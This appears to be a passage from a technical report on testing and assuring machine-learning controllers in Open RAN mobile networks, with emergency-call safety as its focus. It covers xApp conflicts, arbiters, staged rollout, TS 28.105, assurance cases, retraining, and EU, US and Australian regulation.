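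The energy saver's rule assumed that cell 2 would keep at least eight free connections for as long as cell 1 slept. This was true at 0:00 but false from 5:00. The load balancer followed its own rule correctly, but it had no input marking some of cell 2's free capacity as reserved. A runtime monitor probably would not have raised an alarm at 5:00, since 14 connections is an ordinary load.

### O-RAN's conflict mitigation

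O-RAN assigns conflict mitigation to the near-real-time RIC. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) describes a version that relies on a database of which xApp sets each parameter, which performance figures each parameter affects, and which xApp is responsible for each figure.

If two xApps request different values for one parameter, the software reports a direct conflict. If a performance figure has worsened, the software checks whether another xApp recently made a change that the database links to that figure, and if so, reports an indirect conflict. It classes an effect with no recorded link as implicit. The platform can therefore block a direct conflict in advance, but it can detect an implicit one only after performance has worsened. Even then, a change in traffic may be the cause, not a controller. Wadud and colleagues found no study in which a physical RIC detected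 an implicit conflict, identified its cause, corrected it and confirmed that the network had recovered.

The usual way to resolve a conflict is to give one xApp priority and block the other. *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN* (Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested this with real radio transmission, one cell and three phones. Every ten seconds, one xApp gave more radio blocks to whichever of two slices had more users, and another divided the blocks equally. Without conflict mitigation, one phone's throughput swung between about 10 and 24 megabits a second. When the platform rejected the equal-split xApp's conflicting commands, the average standard deviation of throughput fell by 78 percent.

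The conflict appeared only after the third phone connected. With one phone in each slice, both formulas give each slice 50 percent, so a joint test with two phones would have missed the conflict. With two phones in the first slice, one formula gives that slice 58 percent and the other still gives 50. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) makes the more general point that running several xApps together does not guarantee that their conflicts will show.

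Blocking would not have prevented the overload in cell 2. The two commands came five minutes apart and set different parameters, so a check for direct conflicts would have passed both. The O-RAN Software Community describes a conflict manager that xApps can ask for guidance before they act, but it lists only direct conflicts as a supported use. ETSI's specification of October 2026 lets the RIC platform ask xApps for help with a conflict, but according to Wadud and colleagues it leaves implementers to decide what kind of help.

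Rollback could have shortened the overload, but it would have started only after connections had failed, and the software would have had to choose the right action to reverse. Returning three users to cell 3 takes seconds and would have brought cell 2 down to 19 connections, while reversing the sleep command takes two minutes.

### The AURA experiment

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *Taming the Agentic RAN*, studied two controllers that react to each other's changes. They ran a software base station called OpenAirInterface with a simulated radio link, one cell of 51 radio blocks, and two phones in separate slices. Both controllers acted every five seconds:

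- The service controller added two blocks to the first slice's quota if its delay exceeded 18 ms, and two to the second slice's quota if its throughput fell below 8 megabits a second.
- The energy controller lowered the cap on the total number of blocks by two if less than 72 percent of the capped capacity was in use, and raised it by two above 92 percent.

The paper is about AI agents, but both controllers followed fixed rules, which makes it easier to attribute instability to their interaction.

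AURA is an arbiter, a program that receives every proposed change and admits it only if the quotas fit under the cap, with the first slice at or above a floor. At least eight seconds must also have passed since the last change to the same setting, and the new change must be at least one block. When proposals compete, restoring service takes priority over saving energy.

The eight seconds follow from the loop delay, the time before a change shows up in the measurements used for the next decision. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang added up the five seconds between decisions, about one second for measurement and 0.27 seconds for applying the change, then rounded the total up to an estimate of seven seconds. Only the 0.27 seconds was measured directly.

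Suppose the first slice needs two more blocks. The controller adds them, but five seconds later the measurements still show the old delay, so it adds two more. With a step of $\delta$ blocks, a loop delay of $\tau$ and an interval of $T$ between decisions, the overshoot is at least

$$\delta \left\lceil \frac{\tau}{T} \right\rceil = 2 \times \left\lceil \frac{7}{5} \right\rceil = 4 \text{ blocks}$$

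If the controllers' reactions amplify each other, the overshoot can become a permanent oscillation. Waiting more than 7 seconds between changes to a setting ensures that each change accounts for the previous one. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang prove that, under this condition, the changes eventually stop at a state that respects the limits. But the wait applies to each setting separately, so a quota can still change before the effect of a recent change to the cap is visible.

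They ran each arrangement five times for six minutes, with two periods of higher load:

| | Fixed settings | Service controller alone | Both, no arbiter | Both, with AURA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement of first slice's quota (blocks) | 0 | 19.0 | 10.4 | 1.4 |
| Movement of the cap (blocks) | 0 | 0 | 8.4 | 0.4 |
| First slice: delay too high | 82.8% | 81.7% | 84.5% | 92.9% |
| Second slice: throughput too low | 0.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% | 0.3% |

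(The movements exclude the first 40 seconds, and the percentages are shares of measurement windows.)

AURA steadied the settings and protected the second slice, but the results are weak evidence that the interaction between controllers caused the trouble. The second slice did worst when the service controller ran alone, and the cap could not move then because only the energy controller changes it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang did not test the energy controller alone. In the second period of high load, the cap moved by 0, 2, 0, 2 and 6 blocks in the five runs without an arbiter, so only one run reached the four blocks that the theory predicts for an oscillation. Also, only 11 of the 548 rejected proposals came too soon under the eight-second rule. The other 537 broke the limits on quotas and the cap.

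For emergency traffic, the most worrying result is that the first slice, which the system was supposed to protect, had excessive delay most often with AURA. Delay on the simulated radio link was poor in every arrangement, and the researchers could not fully explain the difference. The final quotas of 26 and 18 blocks fill the cap of 44, so the arbiter must reject any increase for the first slice until the cap rises. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang suggest allowing a single proposal to change both the quota and the cap.

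The wait also slows large changes. Raising an emergency slice from 26 to 36 blocks in steps of two takes five changes, and the last comes at least 32 seconds after the first. An operator could exempt increases for emergency traffic from the wait, since increases alone can't oscillate, but the proof would not cover that version.

### Decisions that carry their assumptions

AURA checks a change once, when a controller proposes it. The sleep command in the worked case would have passed such a check, because its assumption failed five minutes later. Belter and Głąbowski propose storing each decision $d$ together with the assumptions $\alpha$ it needs and the resources and other controllers $\delta$ it depends on. The decision remains valid at time $t$ if

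$$\text{Valid}(d,t) = \big(\text{State}(t) \text{ satisfies } \alpha\big) \land \big(\text{Dependencies}(t) \approx \delta\big)$$

When a dependency changes, the software checks the decision again. It can then accept, modify, delay, reject or reverse an action.

In the worked case, the sleep command would include the assumption "cell 2 has at least eight free connections". When the load balancer proposes moving three users to cell 2, the software calculates that only six would remain free. It could allow one user to move, which leaves exactly eight, or wake cell 1 first. The check has to happen before the move, because if the software checked only after the accident, cell 1 would still need two minutes to wake.

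Belter and Głąbowski present an architecture and a formal model, with no experiments. A neural network doesn't list its assumptions, so they suggest assembling a list from operators' rules, the conditions at the time of the decision, explanation tools and past results. If the list is incomplete, the software may treat a decision as valid only while the relevant conditions stay as they were. In a live network, where load changes every second, this could trigger constant rechecking. The model's $\approx$ sign also leaves open how much change is acceptable, which is difficult to decide.

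The checks also take time, which has to fit within the control loop:

$$T_{\text{decision}} + T_{\text{assurance}} + T_{\text{enforcement}} \le T_{\text{control}}$$

If a 10 ms loop spends 4 ms on the decision and 1 ms on applying it, 5 ms remain for comparing it with other controllers' decisions. Suppose each comparison takes 0.01 ms. With 50 controllers, comparing every pair takes about 12 ms, which is too long, but comparing one new decision with the other 49 takes only 0.5 ms. Predicting the combined effect of several decisions would take much longer. Belter and Głąbowski therefore put simple checks before the action and run deeper analysis in parallel. If time runs out, the software rejects the lower-priority action.

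The proposal works best for slow decisions such as sleep commands, which stay in force for minutes and leave time for analysis. Fast controllers can still violate the assumptions behind a slow decision, so the slow software should translate those assumptions into fixed limits. For example, an action filter can check in microseconds that cell 2 has no more than 12 connections while cell 1 sleeps.

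### The number of combinations to test

Testing controllers together quickly becomes impractical:

| Controllers | Pairs | Groups of three | All groups of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 26 |
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,013 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | About 1 million |
| 50 | 1,225 | 19,600 | About $10^{15}$ |

An operator plans to run only one of these groups, but a different group will run whenever a controller crashes or falls back to conventional logic. Testing all 45 pairs under each of the 243 combinations of conditions in the operating envelope described earlier takes 10,935 tests. Retraining one of the ten controllers invalidates the results for the 511 groups that include it, 9 of which are pairs.

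Pairwise tests are enough in one special case. Zolghadr, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Conflict and Compatibility Conditions for Agents in AI-RAN*, consider controllers that act only when a measurement, such as throughput, leaves an accepted range. They prove that if each pair of controllers has overlapping ranges, at least one value falls within every range, however many controllers there are.

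However, the network may be unable to produce that value. In their simulation of two controllers sharing one setting, the ranges overlapped as long as the throughput targets were no more than 20 megabits a second apart. When the targets were 18 to 20 megabits a second apart, none of the six available settings gave a throughput inside the narrow overlap. The proof also doesn't extend to shared capacity. If three controllers each reserve 40 percent of a cell's capacity, any two reservations fit, but all three together need 120 percent.

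Another way to reduce the work is to profile each application in a sandbox and predict conflicts from the profiles. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* describes PACIFISTA, which uses this method to decide before deployment which applications may run together. PACIFISTA needs one profile per application instead of one test per combination, but retraining an application can make its profile outdated.

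### Fixed territories with checked interfaces

An operator can avoid many of these combinations by giving each controller a fixed set of settings that only it may change, within stated limits. Wadud and colleagues describe a design from 2014 that divides control of the handover offset so that handover tuning can't undo load balancing during congestion. A design from 2018 keeps the load balancer's changes within bounds that are safe for handovers.

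Separate settings are not enough, because the energy saver and the load balancer in the worked case already had them. Each territory also needs an interface that states what the controller relies on and what it guarantees to the others:

| Controller | May change | Relies on | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy saver | Sleep state of cell 1 | Eight free connections in cell 2 while cell 1 sleeps | Announces sleep in advance and wakes cell 1 within two minutes of an order |
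| Load balancer | Handover offsets of cells 2 and 3 | An accurate sleep state for cell 1 | Moves no users into cell 2 beyond 12 connections while cell 1 sleeps |

Engineers then test each controller against its own interface and check that the guarantees cover everything the other controllers rely on. Ten controllers need ten sets of tests and one check of the interfaces, and a retrained controller only has to pass its own tests again. Here, the interface check reveals a gap, because the load balancer can limit how many users it moves but not how many people walk into cell 2 or start calls there. Some component therefore has to wake cell 1 as soon as the reserve starts to shrink, early enough to allow for the two minutes.

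The interface check can also be circular. If it assumes that controller B behaves well to show that A does, and assumes that A behaves well to show that B does, it doesn't rule out both failing at once. Engineers can avoid this with induction, as in the proofs for a single controller, by showing that each controller keeps its guarantees in the next step if all the controllers have kept theirs so far.

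Territories reduce efficiency somewhat, since cell 2 has to keep eight connections free that the load balancer could otherwise use. Radio effects also cross territory borders, because a new antenna tilt in one cell changes the interference in the next. The interfaces therefore need limits on measured effects as well as on settings, including where neighbouring cells belong to different RICs. According to Wadud and colleagues, O-RAN has no specification for resolving conflicts between RICs, so operators have to arrange that coordination themselves.

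## From test evidence to live traffic

A controller that has passed its own tests and the interface checks has still never carried a real call. An operator can move it towards live traffic in stages:

| Stage | What engineers learn | What stays unknown | What stops the rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance tests on stored data and fault scripts | Whether this version meets the written requirements | Behaviour in conditions the tests leave out | Any missed requirement |
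| Emulation | How the controller and a copy of the network affect each other | Errors in the copy | Losing emergency calls that conventional logic would have carried |
| Shadow running | Timing, data gaps and false alarms on the live network | Effects of the controller's own actions | Late outputs, or more unsafe proposals than in emulation |
| A few cells | Effects of real actions on real users | Rare failures | One unexplained failed emergency call, or a slow fallback |
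| Wider rollout | Effects across many cells, and rarer failures | Disasters that have not happened yet | The same, or an alarm in any region |

The operator should set the stopping conditions for each stage before it begins, because staff who have spent a year working on a controller can usually find a reason to dismiss one night of poor performance.

### What shadow running leaves out

In shadow running, the controller receives live data and software records its outputs without applying them. Callers face no risk, so this is a good time to measure how often outputs arrive late, how often the action filter would step in and how false alarms cluster. Engineers can also score forecasts that don't depend on the controller's actions, such as the number of people expected in an area.

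The log doesn't show what the proposed actions would have done. Suppose cells 14, 15 and 16 each carry a load of 30 percent, and cell 15 would take over the users of either neighbour. At 1:00 the controller proposes putting cell 14 to sleep. Nobody applies the proposal, so at 1:05 cell 15 still reports 30 percent, although it would have reported 60 percent with cell 14 asleep. The controller then proposes putting cell 16 to sleep. The two commands would load cell 15 to 90 percent, but a live controller would have received the 60 percent reading and might have left cell 16 on.

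Here the log makes the controller look worse than it is. It can also omit a serious fault. If cell 14 is the only one that reaches a certain basement, putting it to sleep would cut off callers there, but the log doesn't show this because cell 14 never slept.

Reweighting the records, as in importance sampling, doesn't solve the problem. Reweighting needs some examples of each action in each situation, and deterministic conventional logic always takes the same action in a given situation.

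### Why a small trial may see no emergency call

Suppose an operator lets the controller put five rural cells to sleep on 14 nights. Each cell carries one emergency call every five days, and a tenth of these calls come during the hours when cells may sleep. The expected number of emergency calls in the trial is

$$5 \times 14 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 1.4$$

The chance that the trial contains none of these calls is $e^{-1.4}$, or 25 percent. Even if the controller caused half of them to fail, the trial would have only a 50 percent chance of including a failed call. Showing that fewer than 1 percent fail takes about 300 calls without a failure, and collecting that many from these five cells would take eight years.

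A trial is safest where several cells overlap, because a neighbouring cell can pick up a call if the controller makes a mistake. For the same reason, such a trial reveals little about how the controller would perform in a village with only one cell. An operator should therefore widen the rollout by type of cell as well as by number, and leave cells without overlapping neighbours until last. The operator can also run the controller on alternate nights to compare the same streets with and without it.

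Test calls can't simply replace missing real calls. Bounding the failure rate at 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 calls without a failure, more than Australia's emergency service answers in nine days. At 30 seconds each, they would occupy call takers for 2,500 hours. A silent test call may also look like a caller who can't speak. Emergency services therefore restrict test calls, and an operator usually has to agree their number and timing with the call centre in advance. Calls that end at an automated answering point inside the network don't involve call takers, but they also don't test the last link to the call centre, which a few arranged calls can test.

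The size of each expansion matters because a fault affects every cell in the new stage before anyone can stop it. If the five cells complete their 70 cell-nights without a serious failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is still 4.3 percent per cell-night. At that rate, 50 cells would have about two serious failures on the first night, and 5,000 cells would have more than 200.

### What TS 28.105 provides

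TS 28.105 is the 3GPP specification for managing machine learning models in a mobile network, which ETSI also publishes. Release 19 describes these functions:

- **Testing.** The operator can request a test of one model or of a group that will work together. The test report gives the model's output for each example in the test data.
- **Emulation.** The operator can choose an emulated environment, set its scope and duration, and receive the results.
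- **Loading.** The operator can load a model itself or set a policy under which the software does so, such as a minimum test score and permitted hours.
- **Performance evaluation.** The software compares a running model's outputs with network measurements, at intervals the operator can set.
- **Deactivation.** The operator can switch off learned energy saving, handover control or load balancing, either directly or through a policy. It can return to running the network without machine learning or bring back an earlier model.

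The operator can activate each loaded copy of a model separately, so a staged rollout can start with a few cells. The operator can also run a model in shadow mode by receiving its outputs without acting on them. Each model's record must include the conditions in which the operator expects to use it, and this field could hold an operating envelope. However, the field for the model's current running conditions is optional, and without it the software cannot compare those conditions with the envelope.

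Emulation is optional too. A model may go straight from testing to the live network, although the specification warns that doing so "may negatively impact the production network". The requirements for running tests and reporting the results use "shall", while those for choosing performance measures and for emulation use "should". All of these requirements cover what the software can do, and none obliges an operator to use it.

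The clauses on testing, emulation, loading and operation contain no safety threshold that a model must meet. The operator chooses the measures and thresholds. The measures listed for testing are statistical, such as accuracy and mean squared error. A model that is 99.9 percent accurate could still make all its errors on emergency traffic. A training report must include performance on the training data, but performance on separate validation data is optional. The party that trained a model may also test it.

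Release 19 doesn't support reinforcement learning that continues on the live network. ETSI notes that such learning may skip separate testing and emulation, and that new versions could reach the network without an outside command. ETSI calls for a limited range of settings and a set of fallback actions for exploration during training.

### The assurance case

An operator that sets its own pass mark needs to explain why meeting it is enough. It can do this in an assurance case, a document that sets out a claim, the evidence for it, the argument connecting the two, and the assumptions behind each piece of evidence.

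Suppose the claim is that an energy saver causes at most 1 in 100,000 emergency call attempts to miss their deadline, in urban cells within the operating envelope. Part of the case might look like this, with invented figures:

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Assumptions | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| The emergency slice never falls below its floor | Formal proof of the action filter | The floor is high enough, and every action passes through the filter | Still valid |
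| Fallback takes at most 0.3 seconds | 200 test transfers at busy hours | Live transfers are no slower, and the conventional logic can carry the load | Valid unless the new version lets cells run fuller |
| The monitor misses at most 1 percent of unsafe proposals | It caught all of 300 injected faults | Real faults are as easy to detect | Invalid, because the new version may fail in other conditions |
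| The controller makes at most one unsafe proposal per 1,000 hours | 3,000 simulated hours without one | Live conditions resemble the simulation | Invalid |

Writing down the assumptions lets other people challenge them. Optus's checks, for example, relied on the unstated assumption that emergency calls would reroute the way ordinary calls did.

The people who write assurance cases usually want approval, which is an obvious weakness. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people who wrote it assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An operator can reduce this risk by paying someone to argue that the claim is false and by recording every unanswered objection.

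### What a retrained model invalidates

Proofs and statistical bounds for a neural network apply only to the version that engineers examined. A change to the input data can invalidate them even if the network isn't retrained.

It is tempting to keep the old bound if the new version hardly differs from the old one. Suppose both versions make identical decisions throughout 99.9 percent of emergency calls. In those calls the new version fails only where the old one did. In the remaining 0.1 percent it might always fail, so

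$$P_{\text{new}}(\text{failure}) \le P_{\text{old}}(\text{failure}) + P(\text{decisions differ})$$

If the old bound was 1 in 100,000 and a change affected one call in a thousand, the new bound is 0.00001 + 0.001, or about 1 in 990. Almost all of the statistical evidence is lost. Comparing the two versions is still useful because it identifies the situations in which the new version needs the most testing.

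Frequent retraining also prevents live evidence from accumulating. If the operator in the earlier example used the controller in 5,000 similar cells, those cells would carry about 100 emergency calls a night during sleeping hours. With monthly retraining, each version would handle about 3,000 such calls, enough to bound the failure rate at 1 in 1,000 if none failed. The bound for the current version would never get much better, even after ten years.

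Under TS 28.105, an operator can let software retrain a controller when its performance drops, test the new version and load it if it meets the thresholds. For a controller that can affect emergency calls, the loading policy should also require the stored fault tests, a new period of shadow running and another small trial. If the old version is no longer safe, the operator can run conventional logic until the new one is ready.

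The parts of the assurance case that remain valid after the controller is retrained are mostly those about the filter and the fallback. An operator that bases more of its argument on these parts has less to redo after each retraining.

### Binding law in late 2026

The EU AI Act's high-risk category includes AI systems used as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight and test for accuracy and robustness. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). For critical infrastructure, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the updated timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

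Most learned network controllers will probably fall outside the category. The introduction to the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), makes a safety function depend on the purpose the provider states for the system, and excludes systems meant solely for "performance optimisation" or "service efficiency". The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives network optimisation and load prediction as examples outside the category, and an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as an example inside it.

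According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines set two further conditions: the system must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, and the organisation using it must be designated as a critical entity by its government. Even a learned monitor that protects emergency calls might not qualify, since a failed call does not damage the base station.

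The exclusion is open to challenge. The European Commission classes safety components as high-risk because their failure could endanger people's lives and health. The failure of a controller that can put a village's only cell to sleep could endanger lives and health too. The Commission also treats some AI systems for road traffic as high-risk partly because a malfunction could obstruct ambulances, and a network controller can stop someone from calling an ambulance. The guidelines were still a draft in September 2026, and the Commission describes their examples as not exhaustive.

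Two provisions would limit the effect of high-risk status. McCann FitzGerald reports that systems in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly or a public authority uses them. Much could therefore depend on whether retraining counts as such a change. The Act as adopted in 2024 also lets providers of AI for critical infrastructure assess their own systems, so an outside body would not have to test them.

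In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires mobile operators to carry all 911 calls, including those from phones without a subscription. Operators must also report major outages and quickly warn the affected 911 centres. A separate rule requires companies that deliver calls directly to 911 centres to certify each year that they have taken reasonable steps on backup power, separate circuits and network monitoring. Because it applies to those companies, it generally doesn't cover the radio network in which an xApp works. None of these rules requires an operator to test a learned controller before using it.

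In Australia, operators must give callers access to Triple Zero whatever software runs the network, and the regulator's case against Optus concerns this duty. Much of the recent rule-making has dealt with phones. Telecompaper's *ACMA revises rules for blocking phones unable to access triple zero* describes rules that require operators to find and block phones that can't reach the service. Telecompaper's *Australia updates mobile phone standards to strengthen triple zero access* reports a new technical standard for phones that takes effect on 4 December 2026. A Senate inquiry has urged the government to consider taking Triple Zero away from Telstra, according to The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends*. That change would affect who answers the calls but not how operators test the software that carries them.

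American and Australian law can therefore penalise an operator after a learned controller blocks emergency calls, but neither country's law specifies what evidence the operator must have before using the controller on live traffic.

### Standards and guidance

Technical standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding. In the EU, providers that follow officially recognised "harmonised" standards are presumed to comply with the AI Act. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management. European Parliament Research reports that the rest were still in development after the standards bodies had missed two deadlines. Connect Europe and the GSMA (2025), which represent telecom operators, wanted the standards at least a year before the high-risk rules apply, which means by 2 December 2026 for rules that apply from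 2 December 2027.

No widely accepted test yet exists for the safety of AI in a mobile network. The Institute for Telecommunication Sciences, a research laboratory of the US telecom agency NTIA, held a meeting on the subject in February 2026. Its summary, *AI RAN for 6G* (2026), records a presentation by SONIC Labs, a British test facility. SONIC Labs argued that bodies such as 3GPP, ETSI, the O-RAN Alliance and the International Telecommunication Union still need to develop frameworks for validating and testing a system throughout its life, from design to replacement.

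Viavi, which sells test equipment, presented a method for checking whether training data are intact, varied and similar enough to the task's data. It also compared tests in which engineers know a model's structure with "black box" tests, in which they don't and must choose test cases more cleverly. Keysight, another equipment maker, recommended testing on a digital twin before deployment. It noted that operators' data are sensitive and scarce, so developers often have to use simulated data.

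Standards bodies have addressed parts of this problem. The ITU has specified a sandbox, a separate environment in which an operator can train and test models before they reach the live network. ETSI has published general guidance on testing machine learning systems. The O-RAN Alliance recommends training and testing models offline first, and it approves test centres that certify equipment. Those certificates cover whether products follow the interface specifications and work together, so they would not rule out an xApp that exchanges every message correctly but puts the wrong cell to sleep.

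### Should outside testing be mandatory?

A vendor that both trains and tests a controller has a reason to choose easy tests, and TS 28.105 permits this arrangement. An outside laboratory could keep its test cities and fault scripts hidden from developers. It could also test xApps from competing vendors together and combine emergency-call data from several operators, which would help measure failures too rare to measure on one network.

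Operators object to the cost and the delay. While the AI Act was still under negotiation, two industry associations, GSMA and ETNO (2023), argued that network AI should not generally be classified as high-risk. They have an interest in the outcome because their members would pay for the extra work, but the practical objections are reasonable. Without an agreed pass mark, a laboratory would have to invent one. If every retrained version had to wait three months for a certificate, operators might keep a faulty version running or stop improving the controller. A laboratory also can't reproduce a whole national network, and a certificate might make an operator less careful about conditions the tests left out.

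These objections apply mainly to testing the learned model. They are much weaker for the action filter, the fallback and the emergency-call alarm, which change rarely and have requirements that engineers can already state precisely. A regulator could require outside tests of these parts now, repeat them when the parts or the load on them change, and have an independent reviewer examine the assumptions in the assurance case. Requiring certification of each trained model makes less sense until the standards bodies agree on what a model must pass.
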